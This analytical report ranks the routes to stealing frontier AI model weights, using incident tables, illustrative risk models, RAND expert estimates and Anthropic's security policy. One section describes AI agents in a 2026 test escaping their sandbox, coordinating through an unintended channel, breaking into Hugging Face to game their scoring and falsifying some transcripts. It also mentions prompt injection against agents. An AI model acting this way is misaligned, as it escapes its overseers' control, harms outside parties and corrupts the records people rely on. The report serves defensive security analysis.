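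The criminals who came closest to other companies' weights in 2026 were therefore probably looking for something other than the weights. Stolen access to a model brings in money immediately, and the model runs on the victim's chips. Weights are worth more to a buyer, such as a state or a competing developer, that has chips and wants a model nobody else can switch off.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, records its answers, and adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to give the same answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

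In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. The White House made similar accusations in the spring.

In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers, shared subscriptions and proxy services that hid where requests came from. The agencies say the models that benefited include Kimi K3, which Moonshot allegedly trained partly on data from Claude Fable 5. China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese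 AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

Some of the agencies' details conflict. They date DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Neither could have helped train DeepSeek's original R1, which came out in January 2025. The agencies may have the dates wrong. Their claim that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development is also hard to check, because the number of answers a company collected does not measure how much of its model's ability came from them. Training a model as large as Kimi K3 takes a great deal of computing power, whatever data is used.

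Distillation differs from weight theft because it produces a different model, as *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) makes clear in its definition. The new model may have another architecture and may do badly on tasks that the collected answers didn't cover. The distiller also needs a capable base model and the means to train it, while a thief with the weights only has to run them.

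The defences differ too. A cap on data leaving the servers that hold the weights won't stop someone from collecting 10 billion tokens of model output, because the text leaves through the service that the developer sells, spread over thousands of accounts. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 40 gigabytes of text, a fiftieth of the size of a 2-terabyte weight file. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, it costs $100,000, about what some LLMjacking victims were charged in a day.

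The agencies recommend looking for accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altered answers could also mislead honest customers the developer wrongly suspects. Martindale notes that direct collection may be fairly simple to stop, but a distiller can also buy other people's conversations with a model, in which case the model's developer would see only ordinary customers.

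A company that can imitate a model through distillation has less reason to steal it. Suppose that stolen weights would be worth $1 billion to a competitor and that an attempted theft has a 10 percent chance of success. The expected gain from the attempt is $100 million without distillation, but $20 million if distillation already provides 80 percent of the weights' value. A competitor that could face criminal charges might well decide that $20 million was not worth the risk.

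This reasoning is weakest for the models that matter most. Outsiders cannot distil a model that a company uses only internally, and a distiller never sees answers that a safety filter blocks. An intelligence service may also want the weights themselves, for example to find ways around a model's safeguards without the developer noticing. In these cases *f* is close to zero. Better defences against distillation would also make stealing weights more valuable to everyone else.

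### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without any human telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models ran as agents, able to carry out long series of actions on computers by themselves. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited a zero-day vulnerability in internal software to get online, found login credentials exposed on public websites, and used these along with software flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems.

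Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, but without the safeguards in the version customers use.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. At that point the company did not know whose models were responsible. OpenAI's later report describes a deeper intrusion:

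| Reached, according to OpenAI | Not reached or not affected |
|---|---|
| Parts of Hugging Face's production systems, with administrator-level access in places | Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets |
| Credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging | Hugging Face found its published software packages clean |
| Four private code repositories, which the agents downloaded | A change to one private repository never reached a released product |
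| Some private datasets, and a private file from a user's account | OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data |

OpenAI did not report any theft of model weights in its account of the intrusion. The agents were looking for material related to their test, but they obtained the kind of access a thief would want. If they had altered a popular model or software package, the incident could have become a supply-chain attack on the many developers who download from Hugging Face.

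The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and obtained tokens for systems that manage its secrets and cloud identities. OpenAI says these actions did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. They may be more relevant to weight theft than the break-in, because they took place inside a frontier AI company.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the internal software. The responders took the software offline and blocked the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

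After Hugging Face announced its breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July, a day after a new alarm. As in Ding's case, OpenAI had found and dealt with only part of the problem, while the rest continued.

The explanation of the agents' aims also changed. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said they had been trying to get the answers to the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could trick it. The three reviewers also found that agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, although Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have considered their actions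 cheating.

The reviewers' findings are the stronger evidence on this point, because OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts and did not pay them. But they had only six days at the company. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### An AI agent as an insider

For this classification, an AI agent working inside a company resembles an employee because the company gives it credentials and a place on the internal network, so it starts inside the defences that keep outsiders away. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for the internal software, and they first used these to leave each other messages, without exploiting any flaw. For OpenAI, the incident therefore began as a misuse of granted access. For Hugging Face, the same agents were outsiders using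 stolen logins and software exploits. A dataset could reasonably put the incident under any of these three routes, depending on whose breach it recorded.

An outsider can also try to take control of someone else's agent through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read and hoping it will follow them. This is closer to deceiving an employee than to recruiting one. An agent that reads outside material and can also open the weights would give an attacker a path to the weights, even if every employee was honest and careful.

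The comparison with employees is less useful when it comes to choosing controls.

| Control | Human insider | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before giving access | A background check and references | Thousands of repeated tests, though the agent may behave differently in a situation they missed |
| Fear of punishment | Deters many people | Probably deters little, since the agent has no career or freedom to lose |
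| Monitoring | Privacy and cost limit it | The company can record every action and often the agent's written reasoning |
| Blocking ways out | Must cover networks, drives, paper and memory | Mainly the network, unless a person helps |
| Ending access | Close one person's accounts | Stop every copy, and replace any credentials the copies found |

The biggest difference is that agents running the same model do not make independent decisions. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of misusing its access. If they act independently, the chance that at least one misuses its access is about 63 percent, as with the 1,000 employees considered earlier. If they all respond the same way, the chance is only 0.1 percent, but then all 1,000 misuse their access together. The expected number of agents misusing their access is one in both cases, but a company that can contain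 one dishonest employee may be unable to contain 1,000 agents.

The July incident was closer to the second pattern. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents made contact with one another through a channel OpenAI had not intended, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. Human conspirators can also share discoveries, but each person they recruit might report them, and they would be very unlikely to recruit 700 colleagues within a few days.

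The agents also moved quickly, going from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Exit reviews and quarterly audits can catch a departing engineer, but they are far too slow to stop an intrusion like this. An AI company needs limits that work even when no one has noticed a problem, such as a network that cannot carry the weights out and credentials that give access only to what the task requires.

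Agents can also interfere with the evidence. The reviewers found small falsified passages in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Schulte deleted logs at the CIA for a similar reason. In both cases, the remedy is to keep records on a system that the person or agent being monitored cannot change.

No agent is publicly known to have stolen frontier weights, either for an attacker or for its own purposes. But the July incident shows that agents could get past the boundaries of a leading AI company's test environment. It is weaker evidence about the agents companies use in everyday work, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards and was asking the agents in the test to hack. However, developers are likely to run their newest models in research environments, and researchers may need weights nearby.

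### How much weight the cases can bear

Two of the three confirmed weight leaks, LLaMA and Miqu, began with people the developer had allowed to have a copy or with someone close to them. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate. If they were a random sample of all weight thefts, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share that begins this way would run from 9 to 99 percent. Adding Fireworks as a break-in would change the count to two out of four.

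The cases are also a biased sample. The public knows about all three leaks because the weights appeared online, whereas a competitor or an intelligence service would have kept its copy private. The count therefore overrepresents people who want to share a model compared with people who want an advantage from it.

Both developers had also sent the leaked models outside the company before the leaks. These cases are good evidence that a developer loses practical control of weights once it gives them to many recipients, even under a licence, but poor evidence about employees with access to a model that never leaves the company's own servers. They are most relevant when a developer shares frontier weights with cloud companies that host them or outside researchers who test them, although a cloud company has much more to lose from a leak than one of Meta's many approved researchers did.

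The absence of a confirmed frontier theft is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose five leading developers had each kept frontier weights for four years, or 20 company-years in all. If each company had a 14 percent chance of a theft every year, the chance of seeing none would be 0.86^20, or about 5 percent. Having no known thefts would therefore be evidence against annual risks above 14 percent, but it could not rule out 5 or 10 percent. This assumes every theft becomes public. If only half do, the same record is consistent with an annual risk of up to about 28 percent.

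## Ranking the routes to frontier model weights

No theft of private frontier weights has been confirmed, so any ranking of the routes has to combine weaker evidence. Thefts of similar assets show what attackers have done, a simple model shows which steps matter most, and experts can judge methods that rarely become public.

### Counting the known thefts

The table lists 27 thefts that have reasonably detailed public accounts, though a few are only alleged. Each thief or campaign counts once, however many victims there were. The route is the first known step against the organisation that lost the asset, so a deceptive message that delivers a zero-day counts as deception. If the attacker came in through another company, the route counts as a supplier.

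| Theft | Asset | Route | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMSC, 2011 | Source code | Insider | Competitor |
| CIA (Vault 7), 2016 | Source code | Insider | Employee |
| Employers of North Korean remote workers | Source code | Insider | State |
| Google (Aurora), 2009 | Source code | Deception, then a zero-day | State |
| Lapsus$ victims, 2021–22 | Source code | Deception and stolen logins | Criminals |
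| Microsoft (Midnight Blizzard), 2023–24 | Source code | Guessed password | State |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Source code | Exposed logins and software flaws | AI agents |
| F5, from about 2023 | Source code | Software flaw (reported) | State |
| Microsoft (SolarWinds campaign), 2020 | Source code | Supplier | State |
| GitHub, 2026 | Source code | Supplier | Criminals |
| LastPass, 2022 | Source code, later keys | Unknown | Unknown |
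| RSA, 2011 | Keys | Deception, then a zero-day | State |
| Ronin, 2022 | Keys | Deception | State |
| Bybit, 2025 | Control of keys | Supplier | State |
| Salesloft Drift's customers, 2025 | Keys (access tokens) | Supplier | Unknown |
| Microsoft (Storm-0558), by 2023 | Keys | Unknown | State |
| Boeing (Chung) | Know-how | Insider | State (alleged) |
| US stealth technology (Gowadia) | Know-how | Insider | State |
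| Coca-Cola and Eastman (You), from 2017 | Know-how | Insider | Employee |
| Google (Ding), 2022–23 | Know-how | Insider | Employee |
| xAI (Li, alleged), 2025 | Know-how | Insider | Employee |
| AI companies' material at Mercor, 2026 | Know-how (unconfirmed) | Supplier | Criminals |
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Know-how | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Insider (probably an approved researcher) | Individual |
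| Mistral's Miqu, 2024 | Weights | Insider (a customer's employee) | Individual |
| NovelAI, 2022 | Weights and source code | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fireworks AI's customers, 2026 | Weights | Supplier | Criminals |

The next table shows the number of these thefts by route, alongside Verizon's figures for breaches of all kinds. The last column covers the four weight thefts plus the cases of Ding, Li, Mercor, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

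| Route | All breaches (Verizon) | Source code (11) | Keys (5) | Know-how (7) | Weights (4) | AI companies (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | About 4% | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Deception and stolen logins | 35% | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Software flaws | 31% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppliers | No separate figure | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unknown (for Verizon, also other routes) | 34% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

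Verizon's column adds up to more than 100 percent because the insider figure has a different base from the others.

Insiders are the least common route in breaches generally, but the most common in thefts of know-how and thefts from AI companies. Deception and stolen logins rank narrowly first for source code and tie with suppliers for keys. Some of this variation probably reflects real differences between the assets, since many employees handle know-how every day but very few people ever touch a signing key. However, much of the public evidence about stolen know-how comes from court cases, which over-represent thefts by insiders.

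The ranking depends heavily on how a few cases are classified. Aurora, RSA and Hugging Face each involved both software flaws and either deception or stolen logins. Counting all three as software flaws would raise that route from one case to four and cut deception and stolen logins from six to three. Among AI companies, insiders lead only because the LLaMA and Miqu leaks count as misuse of granted access. Without them, insiders and suppliers would tie at two cases each.

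The samples are also tiny. Even if the nine AI cases were a random sample, the four insider cases would be consistent with a true insider share anywhere from 14 to 79 percent.

Sorting the thefts by attacker instead of asset gives a slightly firmer result. States were behind 11 of the 27 thefts, and they used every route: deception or stolen logins in four cases, insiders in three, suppliers in two and a software flaw in one. The route in the remaining case is unknown. Three of the four criminal thefts came through suppliers. The fourth, the Lapsus$ campaign, had many victims but counts as one theft.

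### Correcting for unrecorded thefts

These counts still need correcting for thefts that never enter the record. If *o* is a route's observed share and *d* is the chance that a theft by that route enters the record, the route's true share is proportional to *o*/*d*.

All the figures in this example are illustrative.

| Route | Observed share | Chance of detection | Observed share ÷ chance | Corrected share |
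|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 50% | 0.8 | 62.5 | 24% |
| Stolen logins | 30% | 0.3 | 100 | 38% |
| Insiders | 20% | 0.2 | 100 | 38% |

The route that looked most common now ranks last. The third calculation also gives an estimated total of about 262 thefts for every 100 on record.

The correction is most sensitive to the chance of detecting an insider, which is also the hardest number to measure. Nobody knows it to within a factor of two. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the insiders' corrected share would be 55 percent, and if it were 0.4, their share would be 24 percent.

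In the known cases at AI companies, thefts by insiders outnumber thefts with stolen logins by four to one. Stolen logins would still be the more common route if insider thefts were more than four times as likely to become public. That is quite possible, since the LLaMA and Miqu weights appeared online and the cases against Ding and Li went to court.

The correction can't recover a route that is missing from the record. None of the nine AI cases is classified under software flaws, so the corrected count for that route is zero whatever chance of detection we divide by.

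### A model of yearly risk

Another approach is to estimate the steps of a theft separately. For each route:

yearly risk = attempts per year × chance of entry × chance of reaching the weights × chance of getting them out

Each chance is conditional on the previous step succeeding. The result is the expected number of thefts per year. When that number is small, it is close to the probability of a theft in a given year. The inputs below are again illustrative and describe a developer with good but imperfect defences.

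| Route | Attempts per year | Entry | Reaching the weights | Getting them out | Intrusions per year | Thefts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| Stolen logins | 50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.010 |
| Software flaws | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| Total | | | | | 3.7 | 0.038 |

The total comes to one theft every 26 years. Insiders account for only 5 percent of the intrusions but 47 percent of the thefts, because an insider starts much closer to the weights. Stolen logins account for 68 percent of the intrusions and 26 percent of the thefts. An accurate survey of how intrusions begin could therefore rank the routes in nearly the reverse order of their share of weight thefts.

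The model also shows how much different defences could help. If better login security cut the chance of entry with a stolen login by 90 percent, the total would fall by 24 percent, from 0.038 to 0.029. Halving the chance of getting the weights out would halve the total, because every route includes that step.

Reducing the number of people with access falls between the two. An insider figure of 0.2 attempts per year could represent 200 people who each have a one-in-1,000 chance a year of trying to steal the weights. Cutting that group to 50 people would lower the total by 36 percent. It might also make stolen logins less useful, since fewer accounts would have access to the weights.

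These percentages probably overstate how much entry controls help. The 24 percent figure holds only if the attackers the new login security stops are as capable as those who still get in. If it mostly stops amateurs, who would never have reached the weights anyway, the benefit is much smaller.

Attackers can also change routes. Suppose the company improves its login security, and attackers switch 20 of their 50 yearly login attempts to exploiting software flaws. Risk from logins nearly disappears, falling to 0.0006, but risk from flaws doubles to 0.020, and the total rises slightly, to 0.0386. This is an extreme case, since many people who can use a stolen password can't find or buy a useful exploit, but it becomes more realistic as AI makes exploits cheaper.

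The table leaves out suppliers because some have much closer access to the weights than others. A break-in at a data-labelling firm may bring an attacker no closer to the weights, while a tampered library inside the program that runs the model could skip most of the third step. With two attempts per year, a 5 percent chance of entry, a 50 percent chance of reaching the weights and a 20 percent chance of getting them out, tampering with such a library would add 0.010 expected thefts per year, as much as stolen logins or software flaws.

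The ranking depends on how often insiders try to steal the weights. Insiders stay in first place if they make more than about one attempt every nine years. No public data establishes whether a frontier developer faces more or fewer attempts than that, and a developer that gives AI agents access to its internal systems would have to count the agents as insiders along with its staff.

### What RAND's experts judged

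RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* contains the most detailed public set of expert estimates, scoring 38 attack vectors for each of the five attacker tiers. A score of 1 means that one operation by an attacker in that tier has up to a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent.

The 32 people RAND interviewed included 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures in the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. RAND first asked for estimates, then showed the experts draft scores and invited corrections, and then held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to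 concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, so some of the published scores may rest on few opinions and a lack of objections.

The final numbers are rough averages of the experts' estimates and also reflect some of their verbal comments. RAND overruled an expert only when the expert called an attack infeasible for a tier whose members had already carried it out.

These are the scores for some of the vectors closest to the four routes, with a few others for comparison.

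| Route | Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Insiders | Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Deception and stolen logins | Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Deception and stolen logins | Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Software flaws | Flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
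| Software flaws | Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers | Code the company builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers | Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Other | Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Other | Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Other | Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The scores favour deception for criminals (OC3), with only two of the 38 vectors getting a 5: social engineering, and expanding access once inside. The scores barely distinguish the routes for top states (OC5), with 20 vectors getting a 5, including at least one from each route. Because the top score covers everything above 80 percent, the scale can't show which method a top state would choose when most of them would probably work.

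The scores are also not chances of stealing the weights, because RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to them, even if several more steps remain. Deceiving a junior employee and bribing an engineer who can access the weights could both count as successes, although the second leaves far less to do. In the yearly model, the scores therefore combine the chance of entry with part of the chance of reaching the weights.

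RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with defences equivalent to SL1, RAND's lowest security level. A frontier developer should be harder to attack, and its defences probably affect some routes more than others. A well-run company can patch known flaws within hours, which would greatly reduce the score of 5 that patched flaws receive at OC4 but do much less to reduce the score for bribery.

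The OC3 scores are also harder to interpret because that tier combines criminal gangs with employees acting alone. RAND scored each tier by its most capable member for each attack. The 4 for bribes and cooperation may therefore reflect what a willing insider can do more than a gang's chance of finding one.

The experts agreed most about digital attacks. Their views varied widely on human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring or planting people), suppliers and physical access, and varied more for the strongest attacker tiers, OC4 and OC5, than for the lower ones. The averages are therefore least reliable for the attackers who worry developers most. The experts did agree that insiders are a significant source of risk, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2, the second-lowest security level.

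Some of the 2024 scores already look too low. RAND marked social engineering, password guessing and all five AI-specific vectors as likely to change quickly. Distillation scored only 2 at OC4, but American agencies now accuse six Chinese companies of using it on a large scale against leading models. RAND's attacker tiers also assume human attackers with a budget. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked companies, so intrusions like the one at Hugging Face in July are not limited to one developer's models.

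### The 2026 study of algorithmic insights

RAND's later study, published by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in July 2026, drew on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. It lists 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including drawing secrets out of someone in a friendly conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and getting information from former employees.

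The participants consistently treated human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. This ranking fits the incident table, in which insiders were behind five of the seven thefts of know-how. The ranking is weaker evidence about weights, because several of the methods that worried the participants work only on small secrets. However, recruiting someone who can copy the file would work for both know-how and weights.

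The experts also rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs: exposed credentials, configuration mistakes, social engineering, former employees and compromised software components. They thought these attacks require little skill because they succeed mostly through the defender's failures. Exposed credentials are common, and the study cites a figure of 5.5 unprotected secrets for every 1,000 changes uploaded to GitHub. At that rate, a team that uploads 2,000 changes a month would expose 11 secrets a month.

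The result for software components differs markedly from 2024, when RAND gave amateurs a 1 for the same kind of attack. The Shai-Hulud and LiteLLM cases suggest that these attacks have become easier, but both came after the workshop. The difference may also come from the asset, since ideas are stored on many more machines than weights are, or from the scoring method. In the later study, each expert answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score could therefore mean that nearly every expert thought an attack was possible, even if they all expected it to usually fail.

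Readers can't check this against the individual scores, because the appendix the study cites for the full results is about dividing secrets between teams.

The choice of experts may have influenced the emphasis on people. Three of the 20 specialised in human intelligence and one in supply-chain attacks. Professional background clearly affected opinions about physical protection. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that expensive measures such as shielded rooms were worthwhile, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The intelligence specialists may have seen operations the others have not, or they may be used to protecting a different kind of organisation.

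### Rankings for three kinds of attacker

The rankings below are judgements based on all this evidence. They apply to a frontier developer that patches quickly, uses strong login security and keeps its weights on its own servers or those of its cloud hosts. They exclude thefts by employees acting alone, which are insider cases by definition.

| | Criminals | Rival companies | Top states |
|---|---|---|---|
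| 1 | Deception and stolen logins | Insiders | Insiders |
| 2 | Suppliers | Suppliers | Software flaws, mainly zero-days |
| 3 | Software flaws | Deception and stolen logins | Suppliers |
| 4 | Insiders | Software flaws | Deception and stolen logins |
| Confidence | Moderate for first place, low for the rest | Moderate for first place, low for the rest | Low |
| Assumption that would reverse the order if wrong | Useful zero-days stay too expensive for most gangs | Rivals do their own stealing | One insider can get most of the way to the weights |

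**Criminals.** Deception ranks first because it is cheap, it worked repeatedly for Lapsus$, and RAND's experts gave it their highest score for this tier. Suppliers rank a close second. Most of the criminal thefts in the incident table went through suppliers, but none of those is known to have reached a frontier model's weights. Insiders rank last because the people with access to weights are expensive to bribe. Criminals paid customer-support staff to copy Coinbase's records, but the engineer whom xAI accuses of theft had received about $7 million from selling company stock.

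Software flaws would top the ranking if zero-days became cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the market price of a single zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the product, so the cheaper ones already fit the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation. If AI cuts the price of flaws in edge devices to a few thousand dollars, a gang could attack many companies in a day without deceiving anyone.

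**Rival companies.** Insiders rank first because a competitor can legally hire a developer's staff, and a new employee may bring stolen files whether or not the competitor asked for them. Sinovel went further and paid an engineer for AMSC's source code. Breaking into a competitor's network is harder to defend in court. Suppliers rank second because competitors often use the same vendors and may be able to recruit people there. This ranking rests almost entirely on cases of stolen code and know-how, as no rival is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights.

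Distillation may make stealing weights unnecessary for many rivals. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the six companies accused of distillation targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. But if a government steals weights and passes them to a favoured company, the ranking for states applies, even though a rival ends up with the model.

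**Top states** can probably use any of the routes. SecurityWeek quotes RAND's 2024 conclusion that protecting models connected to the internet from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". The ranking for them is therefore a guess about which route a state would find most reliable and least likely to expose it.

Insiders come first because they start closest to the weights and may go unnoticed for years. Zero-days come second because a state can use them from abroad without risking an agent. Deception and stolen logins rank lower, although they were the most common route in the known cases, accounting for four of the eleven state thefts. Two of those four dated from 2011 or earlier, and a third relied on a test account without MFA. A developer with good login security should have closed most of those openings, and a state can choose another route. This ranking applies to a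 foreign state that wants to stay hidden. A government willing to use its legal powers or its army against a company on its own territory needs none of these routes.

Which route ranks first depends mainly on how much one insider can do alone. In the yearly model, an insider who tries to steal the weights has a 30 percent chance of reaching them. If requiring a second person's approval cut that below about 17 percent, insiders would rank behind both stolen logins and software flaws. An insider could still help hackers by telling them where the weights are and which systems to avoid. With the same illustrative figures, a single attempt through a software flaw has a 0.05 percent chance of ending in theft. If the insider's help raised the hackers' chance of reaching the weights from 5 percent to 30 percent, the attempt would be six times as likely to succeed. The insider would never have to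 open the file, so controls on who can copy the weights would not detect this help.

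## Whether AI companies' security priorities match the ranking

Frontier AI companies publish security plans, some of which list the attackers the company does not expect to stop. Comparing these plans with the ranking shows whether the companies are preparing for the most likely thefts. RAND's security levels provide a common scale for the comparison.

### RAND's five security levels

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND describes the measures as rough minimums and does not certify anyone against them.

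| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products, multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, hardware keys for sensitive actions, control over every copy, supplier reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted programs for using the weights, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
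| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing, isolated storage, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing means running a model on the kind of chip that keeps data encrypted in memory.

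RAND's threat model includes insiders only from SL3 upward. A company at SL2 may have encrypted storage and well-guarded data centres, but RAND did not choose those measures to stop a dishonest employee. SL3 reduces the number of people authorised to access the weights and restricts how they can do so. A researcher can run or adjust the model through a program that makes the weights hard to copy. The program also obstructs an outsider who has taken over the researcher's account.

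RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. The experts also found it easier to agree on which measures belong at each level than on which ones improve security most, so it is hard to say how much safer a company becomes by adopting one or two measures from SL4.

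### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and its exclusions

Anthropic has published more detail than most developers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ASL-3 standard, which the company applied to Claude Opus 4. Under this standard, Anthropic aims to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal the weights. These include criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, "basic" insiders, and state groups whose attacks are broad and untargeted.

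Anthropic's security standard excludes three kinds of attacker: states that specifically target Anthropic, roughly ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated" insiders. The last term is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. Insiders count as sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access, even if they know nothing about hacking. The standard still covers expert hackers on staff who lack such access.

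Anthropic adopted this definition on 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic presented the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, later one of the three reviewers of the Hugging Face intrusion, objected that nobody outside the company knew how many employees could get such access, and that it might be a large fraction. Outsiders can't judge whether the change was minor without knowing that number.

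The exclusion matters because insiders account for 47 percent of expected thefts in the illustrative yearly model. If all those insiders had access to systems that process weights, Anthropic could stop every attacker in its scope and still face nearly half the risk.

Anthropic leaves out states because, it argues, testing should confirm that a model at this level would add little to their ability to do harm. That is reasonable for biological weapons, the main danger ASL-3 addresses, since a state with its own weapons scientists may gain little from the model. The argument is weaker for theft in general, because a state could also want the weights to help its own AI companies or to run hacking operations without Anthropic watching. A state with a copy could also pass it to someone with fewer scientists.

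The boundary is also hard to apply during an attack. Suppose a state group sends the same malicious file to 500 technology companies and then concentrates on the three where it worked. The first step is in scope and the rest probably isn't, but a defender at one of those three companies sees it all as a single intrusion.

### The controls Anthropic names

Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls for ASL-3. It considered the limit on outgoing data the most unusual, and reported that setting it up had forced the company to work out how data leaves its systems, which also helped its investigators. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a second person's approval, a physical security key and a stated reason, and the access expires automatically.

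Anthropic's staff computers run only approved programs, which blocks simpler malware. The company buys hardware from a restricted list of vendors, scans the software packages it uses and checks signatures when it builds its own programs. Outside companies that host its models must have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders.

Anthropic does not mention confidential computing or background checks on staff when describing its security measures, although it notes that its list is incomplete. It says it was working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Any large company has some, but their number may matter more than the number of controls, because the Ronin thief used a forgotten permission and Midnight Blizzard used a forgotten test account.

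### What changed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy behind ASL-3, and by July it had revised the new version four times. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Stronger security appears mostly among the industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

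| Model's ability | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replaces scarce experts in creating new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Ambitious security research and monitoring of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive |

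The recommendation for automated research therefore covers the insiders that ASL-3 leaves out. Under it, developers should also ensure that stealing the weights would not make even teams backed by top-tier states much more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4 may not be enough, because RAND defines it as stopping a leading state's standard operations but not its highest-priority ones. A model that could do the work of a leading research team would probably be a very high priority.

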